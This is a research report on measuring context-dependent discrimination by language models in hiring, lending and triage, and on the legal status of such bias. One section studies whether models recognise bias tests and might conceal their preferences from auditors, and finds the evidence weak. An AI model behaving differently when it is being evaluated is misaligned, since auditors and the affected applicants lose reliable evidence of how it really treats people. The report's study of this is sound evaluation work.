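The researchers planned 36 comparisons, covering Black, Hispanic, Asian and female applicants in three fields and three formats. None was significant after the Benjamini–Hochberg correction. In hiring, the models shortlisted 56% of applicants, and the rate was 0.2 percentage points lower for Black applicants than for White applicants, a gap that could easily be due to chance. The main test, which the researchers specified before collecting any data, was whether Black job applicants did better under rating than under ranking. The difference was 0.01 standard deviations, with a 95% confidence interval from −0.15 to 0.17.

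The models rated Black names 0.047 points higher than White ones in hiring and 0.045 points higher in lending. Either difference would have been significant if it had been the only one tested. Both are in the same direction as the differences in FairFund-Bench and in most of the newer models tested by Gao and colleagues. Vohra and Ravikiran accept that a reader could see a small, consistent advantage for Black names.

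### How small a bias could the test find?

A result of "no significant bias" is reassuring only if the test could have found a bias that matters. In *Do Large Language Models Show Racial and Sex Bias in Pain Management?*, none of 1,386 comparisons in the larger of two experiments was significant after correction. But the smaller experiment could not exclude gaps of about 20 percentage points in how often models recommended strong opioids.

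Vohra and Ravikiran tested the sensitivity of their analysis by adding a bias of known size to the triage rankings and checking whether the analysis recovered it. It estimated an added gap of 0.50 as 0.48 and one of 0.25 as 0.19. It estimated gaps of 0.10 and 0.05 as 0.08 and 0.03, but could not distinguish either from zero. The method can therefore detect a moderate bias but may miss one as small as those in FairFund-Bench.

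Equivalence tests deal with small biases more directly. An ordinary significance test asks whether the data rule out a gap of zero. An equivalence test asks whether they rule out a gap as large as some margin $m$, which the researchers choose in advance. If the estimated gap is $d$ and its standard error (a measure of its imprecision) is $s$, the test succeeds when

$$-m \;<\; d-1.645\,s \qquad\text{and}\qquad d+1.645\,s \;<\; m$$

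The test passes only if the whole range of plausible gaps is smaller than the margin in both directions. Vohra and Ravikiran used the gaps from FairFund-Bench as margins, 0.090 points for ratings and 0.067 places for rankings. For hiring ratings, the far end of the range was 0.084 points, just inside the margin. For hiring rankings, it was 0.174 places, so the test failed. They then added 600 groups of applicants to the original 150. The new estimate was 0.008 places with a standard error of 0.027, which brought the far end down to 0.008 + 1.645 × 0.027 = 0.052 places, inside the margin. They disclose that they decided to collect more data after seeing the first estimate. The rankings in lending and triage were too imprecise to exclude a gap of 0.067 places.

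The ranking result does not rule out a small penalty for Asian job applicants. The extended estimate compares Black applicants with White ones, but the margin of 0.067 is Lukk's figure for Asian claimants. Lukk found no ranking penalty for Black claimants.

Vohra and Ravikiran also gave their five models the original aid requests. The gaps went in the same directions as in FairFund-Bench, but neither was significant. The reversal may depend on something particular to those requests, or it may be too small to confirm with an experiment of that size.

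### Do models recognise a test?

People who know they are in a study of prejudice may behave better than usual. If a model also behaves differently in an obvious bias test than in ordinary work, a good result is weak evidence of how it will treat real applicants.

Vohra and Ravikiran measured recognition by showing each model a request it had already answered and asking what the request was for. In one version, the model chose from five options, one of which was a test of fairness or demographic bias. In the other, it answered in its own words. The table gives the share of groups that the models described as a bias test and how often they ranked all four applicants equally.

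| What differed within the group | Bias test, chosen from list | Bias test, own words | All ranked equally |
|---|---|---|---|
| Only the race suggested by the name | 100% | 89% | 100% |
| Only a hobby or neighbourhood | 100% | 89% | 100% |
| Quality and race (disguised test) | 70% | 2% | 0% |
| Quality, with names from one group (placebo) | 74% | 5% | 0% |

The experiment cannot show whether recognising a test affected the models' rankings by itself, because the models nearly always recognised one when the applications were identical. The first row could mean that they recognised the test and hid their preferences. But they also gave equal ranks to applicants who differed only in a hobby, and equal ranks are correct for equal applicants.

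Lukk had a reason to think that equal treatment was specific to race and gender. When requests differed only in the cause of the claimant's need, the typical model split the money equally in only 3% of cases. But the cause of someone's hardship is arguably relevant to a request for aid, while a hobby is irrelevant to a job or loan, so the hobby comparison is the better control. It weakens the case that the models were concealing a racial preference.

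How often the models recognized disguised tests depended almost entirely on whether the question included a list of possible answers. With a list, they called 70% of disguised groups bias tests, but also 74% of placebo groups, which contained no contrast between races, so the list apparently suggested the answer. Without it, the rate for disguised groups fell to 2%. That figure may be too low, because the researchers counted keywords in the answers and did not independently validate the method. Still, the disguise seems to have mostly worked.

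Models also varied widely. After rating a single application, Claude Sonnet 5 chose "bias test" from the list 10% of the time and Gemini 3.1 Pro chose it 96% of the time. No model gave that description in its own words.

A model can recognise a test without changing its behaviour. *Evaluation Awareness Is Not One Capability* (2026) found that recognition and behaviour change do not always go together in open models, so a high recognition rate does not by itself invalidate a result.

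Gao and Kreiss (2025), in *Measuring Bias or Measuring the Task*, varied the wording of the test instead of asking models about it. They gave six open models a physical attribute, such as a moustache or long hair, and measured which pronoun each model associated with it. Some prompts were plain sentences to complete. Others contained an explicit instruction, mentioned gender, or did both. The researchers measured the shift between two prompts as

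$$D=\tfrac{1}{2}\sum_{g}\left|P_1(g)-P_2(g)\right|$$

where $P_1(g)$ and $P_2(g)$ are the probabilities of pronoun $g$ under each prompt. If a model went from 60% "he", 20% "she" and 20% "they" to 20%, 20% and 60%, the shift would be (0.4 + 0 + 0.4)/2 = 0.4. For most of the models, the average shift was about 0.5. Test-like wording made "they" more likely and "he" less likely, and rewording two published benchmarks to emphasise gender sometimes reversed the bias they had found.

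Gao and Kreiss do not conclude that the models knew they were taking a test. The models may instead have learned that text about gender uses more neutral pronouns. Asking for a "gendered pronoun" also changes the task, and choosing a pronoun is very different from choosing an employee. The experiment is good evidence that a benchmark score can depend on wording, but weak evidence that hiring models hide their biases from auditors.

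### List order and unequal applications

The clearest effect in Vohra and Ravikiran's rankings came from listing order rather than race. Applicants listed first gained 0.11 places, a standardised effect of 0.094. This was about twice the largest effect for any demographic group, although the difference between the two could be due to chance.

An auditor who always listed the White applicant first would therefore find a White advantage of roughly 0.11 places in a model with no racial bias. That false gap would be larger than any ranking gap in FairFund-Bench. Rotating the names, as in the table of disguised prompts above, prevents this mistake.

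A subtler error in the researchers' own work made a change in the wording of the instructions look like a cause of discrimination. The schedule for that part of the experiment had attached Black names to weaker applications, so the model's ratings under the new wording showed a gap of 0.32 points against Black applicants. Under the original wording, the same applications had averaged 2.96, compared with 3.39 for those given White names. When the researchers compared like with like, the effect of the wording was 0.01 points. They fixed the schedule, ran the test again and got the same result.

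### How far does the sceptical case go?

These findings support scepticism about context-dependent discrimination in language models. A gap that appears only in some conditions may come from a forced choice, the order of a list, unequal applications or random variation. Researchers who test many conditions will also find some gaps by chance. When Vohra and Ravikiran controlled for these problems, five recent models showed no statistically significant bias after correction for multiple tests.

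The sceptical case is strong against small gaps in simple paired tests, especially rankings that forbid ties. It does not explain the gaps of up to 12 percentage points that Karvonen and Marks found after adding company details to a prompt. The models judged one candidate at a time, so list order and forced rankings could not have caused the gaps, and the résumés were the same for both races. The sceptical case also does not apply to the pymetrics results, which came from real applicants rather than a paired test.

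Vohra and Ravikiran did not test the conditions in which other researchers found the largest gaps. Their prompts were a few sentences long and contained no company details. Names were the only identity signal, so the experiment provides no evidence about dialect or colleges. Most of the models answered without reasoning first, although a small rerun suggests that reasoning makes little difference. For two models in hiring, it reduced the rating advantage for Black names from 0.075 points to 0.009.

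Each comparison also averages over 12 applications, so biases in opposite directions could cancel out, as in a pooled outcome audit. The researchers removed each application in turn and found that no main result moved by more than 0.02. But removing one item from a simple average of 12 moves the average by only one-eleventh of that item's distance from it. A single application's gap could therefore differ from the average by 0.22, several times the size of the gaps in dispute, without moving the result by more than 0.02.

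Sceptics can also be too quick to dismiss an effect as an artefact, because the same effect may occur in real hiring. List order can distort an experiment about race, but employers also send applicants to models in some order. If an employer lists them alphabetically, people called Adams gain an advantage over people called Washington, which could favour some racial groups over others. Likewise, a gap that appears only when a model ranks applicants, or only when it rates them, still matters to applicants if the employer's tool works that way.

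### When poor judgement looks fair

A paired test can also give a misleadingly good result because the tool is bad at judging applicants. *Fairness Is Not Enough* (Webster, 2025) calls this the "Illusion of Neutrality". For example, a tool that gives every applicant the same score has a perfect impact ratio but is useless for hiring.

Webster tested 13 versions of eight consumer AI services, including ChatGPT, Gemini and Grok. Each version rated three résumés, for jobs in finance, human resources and fraud prevention, with 18 different names and with the name removed. The fast version of Grok looked almost perfectly neutral on the finance and human resources résumés, giving every group the same average score as the same résumé without a name.

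In the next test, the services scored résumés that did not match the job. For the human resources post, Grok gave the human resources résumé 92, the fraud résumé 92 and the finance résumé 89. The fast version of ChatGPT gave them 83, 61 and 24. Grok also scored two service workers for a post as finance director. It gave 15 to the one with an ordinary résumé and 92 to the one who had stuffed the résumé with financial terms, such as a mention of overheard conversations about working capital.

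Webster concludes that Grok could not distinguish relevant from irrelevant experience. This is slightly overstated, since Grok did reject a résumé with no business vocabulary, giving it a score of 15. But its equal treatment of names on the finance and human resources résumés is hardly evidence of fairness if it barely considered what the résumés said. Chen and Xiao had a similar problem when they asked for yes-or-no decisions. Most of their models shortlisted every candidate, so no gap between groups could appear.

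Some services that judged résumés more carefully were less even-handed across names. The slower version of Gemini scored the human resources résumé 6.4 points lower with Black men's names than with no name, but did not significantly lower the score for any other group. This looks like context-dependent discrimination, but it could easily be chance. Webster made 234 such comparisons across the services, and about 12 would appear significant by chance at the usual threshold. The Gemini result did not meet the stricter threshold that Webster set for firm conclusions. The study used free versions of general chatbots from 2025, with three submissions for each name, so it cannot show how common the problem is in screening products that employers buy.

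## Does testing the model show how the whole hiring or lending system behaves?

In the paired tests described so far, researchers usually gave an application directly to a model and recorded its answer. In real hiring, an application often passes through several companies' software before a recruiter sees it, and each step can create, widen or offset a gap between groups.

### The path of one application

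Suppose a woman who trained abroad applies for an accounting job. The employer licenses screening software from a vendor, and the software uses another company's language model. A parser sorts her résumé into standard fields, which the software sends to the model with the employer's job description and prompt. The model returns a score, the software ranks her against the other applicants, and a recruiter looks at the top 20.

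| Step | How a gap could arise | Who could see it |
|---|---|---|
| The model maker trains the model | The model links some names or dialects with weaker candidates | The model maker, in its own tests |
| The vendor's parser reads the résumé | It leaves a field blank when it does not recognise a foreign employer | The vendor, if it compares blanks by group |
| The employer writes the prompt | Details about the company change the scores | The employer, if it tests different wordings |
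| The software ranks applicants | A small difference in scores decides who reaches the top 20 | The employer or vendor, if it knows applicants' groups |
| The recruiter chooses | The recruiter copies the ranking or follows a personal preference | The employer, if it records choices by group |

Sharma and Molamohammadi studied how knowledge of a hiring system is split among the companies involved. They reviewed research from three academic databases and compared the EU AI Act, New York City's law and Colorado's AI Act. Employers often cannot inspect the vendor's algorithm, and vendors see little of how employers use it. Job platforms such as LinkedIn may hold the applicant data an auditor needs, but they have no duty to share it. The study took no measurements of its own, so it explains how a chain of suppliers can hide bias but not how often this happens.

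### Why a good result at one step may not carry over

Components can pass separate tests and still discriminate when used together, a problem Sharma and Molamohammadi call "evaluation convolution". Suppose a résumé parser leaves the previous employer blank for 5% of applicants born in the country and 30% of those born abroad. Wherever applicants were born, the ranking model passes 60% of those with complete records but only 10% of those with the blank field. The whole system then passes 57.5% of applicants born in the country and 45% of those born abroad.

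If the vendor tests the ranking model on complete profiles, it finds an impact ratio of 1.00. Checking only the fields that the parser filled in may also reveal no problem. Together, the two components pass 57.5% of applicants born in the country and 45% of those born abroad, an impact ratio of 0.78.

Finding the cause can be just as difficult. In a fictional case in the study, an employer notices that its screener rejects some groups more often. Partway through the contract, the vendor had bought the company that made the matching model, and the version in use differs from the one described in the fairness documents. The vendor blames the employer's cut-offs, while the employer blames the model. Neither can see the design choices made before the purchase, and fixing the problem would require all three parties to make changes.

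The law does not always assign duties to the party that has the information. New York's law, for example, places none on the vendor. Sharma and Molamohammadi go too far in arguing that no single party could audit the whole system even if everyone cooperated. With everyone's cooperation, an auditor could send test applications through the entire chain and compare the results, although this might not reveal which component caused a gap.

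### Does bias grow when a model acts as an agent?

Some newer tools use AI agents, which are models that can take several steps, such as requesting a document, before they decide. Morla, Bellibatlu and colleagues (2026), in *AgentFairBench*, tested whether bias grows as a model's instructions become more like an agent's. They wrote fictitious profiles for hiring, lending and medical triage, and gave each profile six different names, each suggesting a White, Black or Hispanic man or woman.

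The simplest prompt told the model to decide immediately. Others told it to reason step by step, to play an advocate and a sceptical reviewer who must reach agreement, or to choose whether to request one more piece of information before deciding. A control prompt was as long as the reasoning prompt but did not tell the model to reason.

Despite the benchmark's name, none of these prompts ran a real multi-step agent, because each decision came from a single request to a model. One model produced both reviewers' responses in the same answer, and requests for more information went unanswered. The experiment therefore tests how models respond to agent-like instructions, and cannot show whether bias builds up over a series of real actions.

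The researchers collected 7,909 decisions from three Anthropic models and Meta's small Llama 3.1 8B. Of 34 combinations of model, field and prompt, four showed a statistically significant difference between groups after correction for multiple tests. All four were in hiring, and White men's names received the lowest scores in each, 1.4 to 2.7 points below the highest group on a 100-point scale. The gaps did not grow steadily as the prompts became more complex.

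Two of the four differences appeared with the simplest prompt, so a single-decision test would have found them. In one, Claude Sonnet advanced 50.0% of profiles with White men's names and 64.6% of those with Black women's names, a ratio of 0.77. Claude Fable showed a significant difference when it played two reviewers but not when it decided immediately, so a test of immediate decisions would have missed it. But Fable's results with the simplest prompt also changed between the first 12 hiring profiles and the next 12, so the contrast between prompts may be noise.

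A test that recorded only decisions would also miss unequal requests for information. An applicant asked for another document may face a delay or give up, even if the final approval rates are equal. In hiring, Claude Haiku asked for more information in 16.7% of decisions about Black women, 13.3% about Black men, 10.0% about White men and 8.3% about each of the other groups. With only 60 decisions per group, chance could easily explain these differences (*p* = 0.78). Morla and colleagues found no significant difference in requests in any field.

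Their firmest result is a correction to their own method. An earlier draft compared the range of scores across six groups with the difference between two runs of the same prompt, and found that the range was about 2.4 times as large. That looked like bias, but the highest and lowest of six random scores are normally further apart than two random scores. If the noise follows a bell curve with standard deviation $\sigma$, the expected ratio is

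$$\frac{\text{range of six scores}}{\text{difference between two}}=\frac{2.53\,\sigma}{1.13\,\sigma}\approx 2.25$$

An unbiased model would therefore have produced nearly the same result. The error made 32 of 40 comparisons appear to exceed the noise, but only 10 did after the researchers corrected it.

### When several models decide together

In *Emergent Bias and Fairness in Multi-Agent Decision Systems*, Madigan, Kamalaruban and colleagues (2025) had groups of three different models predict whether German bank customers were a high credit risk, or whether Americans earned more than $50,000 a year. The models in each group exchanged messages about each person for up to five rounds, usually until they all agreed. The researchers measured bias in several ways, including the difference in prediction accuracy between men and women.

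The models' individual results did not reliably predict the group's. On the income task, GPT-4.1, Gemini 2.5 Pro and Mistral Nemo had accuracy gaps of 10.8 to 11.5 percentage points when they worked alone, but a gap of 13.3 or 13.6 points when they worked together, depending on the format of the discussion. Another group had a gap of 7.7 or 9.2 points, smaller than any of its members' individual gaps, which ranged from 9.5 to 10.9.

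Discussion usually reduced the accuracy gap slightly. Compared with a single model's gap, its group's gap was a median of 3% smaller on the income task and 8% smaller on the credit task. But in the worst 5% of comparisons, the gap grew by at least 38% on the income task and 45% on the credit task.

This is a good reason to test a group of models as a whole, but the evidence that discussion itself creates bias is weaker. The income test covered only 488 people, so a change of two points could come from a handful of predictions. The single models also had to answer without reasons, while the groups had to give them, and this difference alone could have changed the results. An accuracy gap also does not show which group would get fewer loans, because a model's accuracy for women would fall whether it wrongly rejected creditworthy women or wrongly approved risky ones.

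### What recruiters and loan officers do with recommendations

A person who reviews a tool's output could correct its bias, which is one reason the EU AI Act requires human oversight of high-risk systems. But that review may be brief. For *Resume-ing Control*, Surati, Bellini and Black (2026) interviewed 22 US recruiters, most of whom felt they controlled their hiring decisions. Yet one saw no need to double-check the candidates an AI filter had removed, and another said she could "almost blindly" advance the 15% of candidates an AI agent had approved.

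The recruiters also used AI to write job descriptions, interview questions and scoring guides, and to summarise interviews for hiring managers. One said that people rarely went back to the transcripts. An audit of the screening tool would not cover these uses, although the wording of a job advertisement can change how a model scores applicants. Some recruiters had come to distrust applications polished by AI and relied more on gut feeling about cultural fit. The recruiters' accounts suggest several ways bias could enter but do not measure its effect on any group.

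Experiments show how strongly a recommendation can influence people. In *No Thoughts Just AI*, Wilson, Sim and colleagues gave 528 online participants sets of five résumés and four minutes to choose three. Two White candidates and two from another racial group were similarly qualified, and the fifth was clearly unsuitable, so choosing three suitable candidates meant choosing more from one group than from the other.

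Without recommendations, participants favoured White candidates 49% of the time for high-status jobs. This rose to 90% when a simulated AI recommended only the White candidates, and fell to 9% when it recommended only the non-White candidates. When the AI was more moderately biased and favoured White candidates 74% of the time, participants favoured them 75% of the time. Even participants who thought the recommendations were poor sometimes followed them.

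These participants were not professional recruiters, and the main candidates were about equally good, so copying the AI did not mean choosing someone worse. A recruiter might resist a recommendation to interview someone clearly unqualified. But the experiment resembles the borderline cases in which auditors most need to know whether human review works, and the participants mostly passed on the tool's bias.

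In *Understanding the Impact of Human Oversight on Discriminatory Outcomes in AI-Supported Decision-Making*, Gaudeul, Arrigoni and colleagues tested 1,411 human resources and banking professionals in Italy and Germany. Each acted as an employer or a lender and chose one person from each of 12 pairs of real people. Their pay depended on how well a chosen person had done sums or how much money that person had repaid in a game, so they had a reason to choose carefully.

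Some professionals received advice from an AI that used gender and nationality, favouring men and, less strongly, Germans. Others received advice from a "fair" version that used neither trait, and a third group had no AI. The researchers had told the professionals that the first AI could lead them to discriminate, but the professionals were just as likely to follow it as the "fair" version, and their review did not prevent its discrimination.

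The fair version reduced gender bias in the final choices, though EU Policy Lab (2025), a European Commission team, notes that some remained. The fair version did not reduce nationality bias. Some professionals overrode the fair AI in favour of the kind of applicant they preferred, so human review brought back a bias that the designers had tried to remove. An audit of the AI's recommendations alone would not have detected this.

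Human review had the opposite effect at Jobindex, Denmark's largest job portal. *Human, Algorithm, or Both?* (Kaya and Bogers, 2026) examines 58,765 vacancies for which Jobindex recruiters looked for suitable candidates in a CV database. For each vacancy, a recommender system suggested 100 candidates, whom the recruiter could consider or ignore before searching the database. The recruiters' search results hid names, photos and gender.

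In the 37,070 vacancies where recruiters considered the list, the recommender's top choices had an impact ratio of 0.71 for women compared with men. Among the people the recruiters contacted, the ratio was 0.85. The improvement came partly from the recruiters' choices within the list (0.79) and partly from their own searches afterwards (0.88). In vacancies where recruiters ignored the list, the ratio was 0.81.

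Kaya and Bogers conclude that recruiters and AI together produced fairer results than either alone. The improvement over the recommender is clear. The comparison with recruiters working alone is less certain because recruiters chose when to use the recommender's list, often based on the industry and the difficulty of the vacancy. The ratios also compare the people chosen with everyone in the database, not with those qualified for each job, so the mix of vacancies alone could push the ratio for women below 1.

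The Danish recruiters viewed about 106 CVs per vacancy, while Wilson's participants had four minutes to review five. More time and a wider choice may help people correct a tool, but none of these experiments varied those conditions separately. HIIG, a Berlin research institute, argues from a case study of lending that ambiguous cases require human judgement. Those are also the cases in which Dovidio and Gaertner's student participants discriminated, so a lender would need to check its loan officers' decisions as well as its model's.

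### What an audit of the tool's output establishes

An audit of a tool's output can show whether the tool recommended groups at different rates in the conditions the auditor examined. It does not show who got the job or the loan. If a recruiter chooses only from applicants the tool has passed, the final impact ratio between two groups is

$$R_{\text{final}}=R_{\text{tool}}\times R_{\text{recruiter}}$$

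Here $R_{\text{recruiter}}$ compares how often the recruiter selects members of each group from the candidates the tool passed. If the tool's ratio is 0.90 and the recruiter's is 0.85, both are above four-fifths, but the final ratio is 0.77, which is below it. If the tool's ratio is only 0.75 but the recruiter favours the group the tool disadvantaged, with a ratio of 1.15, the final ratio is 0.86, which is above four-fifths.

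New York's rule does not settle which of these ratios an auditor should report. The final ratio better reflects applicants' chances of getting a job, but the tool's ratio still matters when the tool rejects people automatically. A recruiter can offset the tool's gap by choosing more of the remaining applicants from the disadvantaged group, but this does not help a qualified applicant whom the tool has already rejected.

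## If an audit finds context-dependent discrimination, is it unlawful?

US employment law treats a gap in outcomes differently from a decision that changes with the applicant's name. Suppose an outcome audit shows that a screener passes 60% of White applicants for finance jobs and 42% of Black ones. That gap can support a disparate impact claim, and the employer can raise a business necessity defence by arguing that the screener measures something the job requires. If a paired test shows that the screener accepts an application under one name and rejects it under another, the finding looks like disparate treatment. Business necessity is no defence to intentional discrimination, and only victims of intentional discrimination can claim compensatory and punitive damages under Title VII of the Civil Rights Act.

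An employer's good overall results do not excuse a disparity within them. In *Connecticut v. Teal* (1982), about 54% of Black candidates and 80% of White candidates passed a state agency's written exam for promotion, although the agency went on to promote a larger share of the Black candidates. The Supreme Court still allowed those who had failed the exam to bring a disparate impact claim, because Title VII protects individuals. The case concerned one stage of a process rather than one job among many, but by the same reasoning, an employer should not be able to defend a gap in finance jobs by pointing to balanced totals across all jobs.

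The average result of a paired test does not show whether any particular person was discriminated against. In one of Karvonen and Marks's settings, Claude Sonnet 4 accepted 52.9% of candidates with White names and 64.2% of the same candidates with Black names. If no candidate was accepted under a White name but rejected under a Black one, the name made the difference in 11.3 of every 47.1 rejections under White names, or 24%. A rejected White applicant with only that statistic could not show that the name probably caused the rejection. But with access to the model and the prompt, the applicant's expert could rerun the same application many times under each name, which nobody can do with a human recruiter.

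### Can software discriminate "because of" race?

Title VII forbids discrimination "because of" race, and lawyers disagree about whether that requires a racial motive. *Constitutionality of Disparate-Impact Liability Under Title VII* (2026), an opinion from the Justice Department's Office of Legal Counsel, calls the ban "motive-based". On that reading, an employer that unknowingly bought a biased screening tool has not committed disparate treatment, because nobody involved wanted to treat applicants differently by race.

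The other reading is based on causation. In *Bostock v. Clayton County* (2020), the Supreme Court asked whether changing an employee's sex would have changed the employer's choice. A paired test makes almost exactly that comparison. But the Court also described an employer that "intentionally" relies on sex, so the decision does not clearly cover a penalty that a model learned on its own.

In *Johnson Controls* (1991), a battery maker barred fertile women from jobs that involved lead, to protect unborn children. The Supreme Court treated this as disparate treatment despite the protective motive, because the policy openly classified people by sex. The same reasoning would apply to an employer whose prompt told a model to prefer men. A penalty the model learned is harder to classify, because nobody wrote it down as a rule.

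Early results on intentional discrimination favour employers and vendors. In *Mobley v. Workday*, the leading US case on AI hiring tools, the court dismissed the intentional discrimination claims in July 2024 but let the disparate impact claims proceed, according to Labor and Employment Law Insights.

After an audit finds discrimination, the employer can no longer plead ignorance, but knowledge may not amount to intent. In *Feeney* (1979), a constitutional case, the Supreme Court held that a discriminatory purpose means acting at least partly because of a harmful effect, not merely in spite of it. An employer might say it kept the tool because it was cheap. That answer is more convincing for a gap in outcomes than for a name effect, where the employer knows the tool is using the name to decide. EU equality law largely avoids this problem because direct discrimination there does not require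 proof of fault.

### Is a name effect a race effect?

An employer could also argue that its screener responded to the name rather than to race. Salinas and colleagues make a version of this argument, and the Chilean surname tests showed that a model may mark down names just because they are rare. But a recruiter who rejected every applicant named Lakisha would be unlikely to escape liability by claiming to dislike the name.

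The argument is weaker when an auditor has used many names, matched them for class and familiarity, and found the same pattern with another signal of race, such as a college. Karvonen and Marks's experiment on Mistral is further evidence against it. They edited the model's internal activity to remove race, and a model reacting only to the rarity of names should have changed much less than Mistral did.

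A name effect could also support a disparate impact claim if it produced a large enough gap. Few criteria are less related to a job than an applicant's name. The employer would probably reply that the practice at issue is the screener's overall score, which also reflects skills and experience.

### The Justice Department's opinion

The federal government had turned against disparate impact before the opinion appeared. Executive Order 14281, *Restoring Equality of Opportunity and Meritocracy* (2025), directed agencies to give low priority to enforcing disparate impact rules, including those in Title VII. In September 2025, the EEOC ordered its staff to close all disparate impact investigations.

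In its opinion of 9 June 2026, the Office of Legal Counsel argues that nearly every hiring practice affects some group more than another. It says that if employers are liable for effects alone, they will balance their hiring by race to avoid lawsuits, and that the Constitution does not let the government pressure them to do so. Its main example is *Ricci v. DeStefano* (2009), in which New Haven's fire department threw out a promotion exam because White firefighters had done better on it.

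The office argues that courts can preserve the disparate impact doctrine by using it only to detect likely intentional discrimination, and it interprets each step of a case accordingly.

| Step | What Title VII requires | The office's reading |
|---|---|---|
| Cause | The applicant shows that a particular practice causes the gap | The applicant must also rule out outside factors and the employer's other practices |
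| Justification | The employer shows that the practice is job-related and consistent with business necessity | A practice is presumed job-related, and fails only if it has no plausible link to the job |
| Alternative | The applicant shows that the employer refused an alternative with less impact | The alternative must work equally well and be no more costly or burdensome |

Under this reading, most position-level gaps like those at pymetrics would probably be lawful, because an employer could plausibly link planning or risk-taking to the job. A gap that depends on the prompt is harder to defend. GPT-4o's racial gap with Meta's details, for example, was far smaller under one anti-bias instruction than under another. Changing the instruction costs almost nothing, so if the one with the smaller gap picked equally good candidates, an employer that refused to switch would struggle to defend itself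 even under the office's reading. Karvonen and Marks did not measure how good the chosen candidates were.

The Justice Department said the opinion "helps to implement" the executive order, but the legal argument does not rest on the order, which appears only in a footnote, as part of another rule's title. The opinion relies more on *Louisiana v. Callais*, a 2026 decision in which the Supreme Court narrowed the Voting Rights Act to cases that strongly suggest intentional discrimination. The opinion does not cover age discrimination, which falls under a different statute.

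The opinion binds only the EEOC and is not a court ruling, as the law firm Epstein Becker Green explains in *The Death of Disparate Impact*. Applicants can still sue. When an Amazon driver challenged the EEOC for closing her investigation, a federal judge dismissed the case in November 2025 but noted that she could sue Amazon directly. But private suits are a weaker check on context-dependent discrimination than agency investigations, because a rejected applicant sees only one decision.

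### What the opinion's critics say

Burrows, the EEOC's former chair, replies that the law forbids only *unjustified* disparate impact. Burrows cites a case the EEOC settled in 2021, in which a trucking company had rejected women because of a test it could not link to the job, even though some of them had already done the work successfully. On this view, disparate impact law gives employers a reason to check that an AI tool measures what its vendor promises.

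Burrows and other former EEOC leaders published a longer rebuttal in July, which the law firm Husch Blackwell summarises in *EEOC Rescinds 40-Year-Old Guidance* (2026). They point out that since 1964 Title VII has also banned practices that "deprive or tend to deprive" people of opportunities, wording that does not mention motive. They add that the office relies on Justice Scalia's opinion in *Ricci*, which no other justice joined, and that *Callais* concerned deliberate use of race in drawing voting districts. The National Women's Law Center's *OLC EEOC Opinion Explainer* (2026) argues that the office also disregards what Congress intended when it wrote disparate impact into the statute in 1991.

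The critics have the stronger argument about the statute. The statute requires employers to show that a practice is job-related, and presuming that nearly every practice is job-related largely reverses that burden. The constitutional question is more open, because the majority in *Ricci* expressly left it undecided and *Callais* suggests that the present court may be receptive. Lawyers and scholars interviewed for *DOJ Unintentional Bias Memo Confounds Employers on Hiring Tests* (Bloomberg Government, 2026) said the DOJ opinion lays the groundwork for asking the Supreme Court to revisit *Griggs*.

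### Bias in favour of minorities or women

Many of the gaps in realistic tests of language models favoured Black or female candidates, and those gaps can be unlawful too. In *Ames v. Ohio Department of Youth Services* (2025), a heterosexual woman claimed that her employer had favoured gay colleagues. The Supreme Court held that plaintiffs from majority groups do not have to meet a higher standard of proof. *Ames* concerned disparate treatment, but the Office of Legal Counsel argues that disparate impact law also protects majority and minority groups alike, and Burrows agrees. An employer that used Mistral with the Meta prompt, where the impact ratio for White candidates was 0.75, could therefore face claims from White applicants.

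An employer that corrects a gap may itself break the law. Since 1991, Title VII has banned employers from adjusting test scores, or using different cut-offs, by race or sex. An employer that found a gap in finance jobs could not, for example, add five points to every Black applicant's score. *Ricci* also limits what an employer can do after seeing the results, by requiring a strong basis in evidence that the employer would otherwise be liable for disparate impact.

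The majority in *Ricci* did accept that, before using a test, an employer may consider how to design it to be fair to people of every race. Comparing several prompts in advance and choosing one for all applicants seems to fit that description. The Office of Legal Counsel takes the stricter view that even a neutral change is intentional discrimination if its purpose is to alter the racial balance. Under that view, many searches for less discriminatory alternatives would be legally risky, even though the office expects plaintiffs to identify such alternatives.

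Removing a name effect is safer, because the aim is to stop the tool from using race, but it can widen the gap in outcomes. The screener in the earlier example passed 60% of both groups only because it favoured Black names. Removing that favouritism would lower the impact ratio from 1.00 to 0.85. The employer would have removed evidence of disparate treatment but created a gap that a plaintiff could cite in a disparate impact claim.

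### State law

State law can still apply to unintentional discrimination, whatever federal agencies decide. California regulators say existing discrimination law fully covers automated hiring tools, and legislators are considering further testing duties, according to PYMNTS's *California Tightens Scrutiny of AI Hiring Tools Amid Reports of Racial Bias* (2026). Under state regulations in force since October 2025, anti-bias testing is relevant to a claim or a defence, and a court can consider the testing's quality, recency and scope, its results and the employer's response. A test with a single prompt should therefore help an employer less than one that covered the prompts and jobs the employer actually used.

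Since January 2026, Illinois has barred employers from using AI that has a discriminatory effect and from using ZIP codes as a stand-in for a protected group. The law also requires employers to tell applicants about the AI, but it does not require an audit. New Jersey's disparate impact rule, which mortgage lenders are challenging, also covers employers' automated tools.

Colorado's position is the least settled. Its AI Act of 2024 went further than the others by requiring reasonable care to prevent algorithmic discrimination. It also offered a defence to companies that found and fixed a violation through their own testing. Legislators postponed the act in 2025, before it took effect, under pressure to rewrite it.

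The executive order also tells the US Attorney General to look for grounds on which federal law might override state disparate impact rules.

### *Mobley v. Workday*

Derek Mobley, a Black man over 40 with anxiety and depression, applied for more than 100 jobs through Workday's recruitment software and got none. He sued Workday, not the employers. The court has not decided whether the tools discriminate, but it has allowed the claim that Workday acted as the employers' agent to proceed. *The Workday Rulings So Far Point at the Employer’s Own Settings* (Strydom, 2026) describes how the judge compared Workday's tools with a spreadsheet. If an employer uses a spreadsheet to filter out everyone over 40, the spreadsheet's maker is not responsible, but Workday may be, because its tools allegedly recommend some candidates and reject others.

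That distinction is hard to apply when discrimination depends on settings. If a gap appears only after an employer writes a particular prompt, the employer and the vendor can each blame the other. The court has not yet decided how to separate an employer's preferences from the effects of Workday's algorithms.

In May 2025, Judge Rita Lin provisionally let the age claim proceed as a collective action, which other applicants can join. In June 2026, she also allowed claims under California law because Workday allegedly designs and runs its tools there. Maatman, Brown and Underwood conclude in *California Federal Court Grants In Part And Denies In Part Workday’s Motion* that California law may therefore protect applicants who live and apply for jobs in other states.

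On 10 November 2026, Workday asked the court to break up the collective of more than 15,000 people who had joined the age claim, and to refuse the plaintiffs' request for nationwide classes covering race, sex, age and disability. According to Bot Mutiny's *Workday Asks Judge to Block AI Hiring Class Action* (2026), Workday argues that there is no evidence its AI scored most of the people who joined. It also argues that a court could judge its role only job by job, because each customer configures the features. The hearing is on 9 March 2027.

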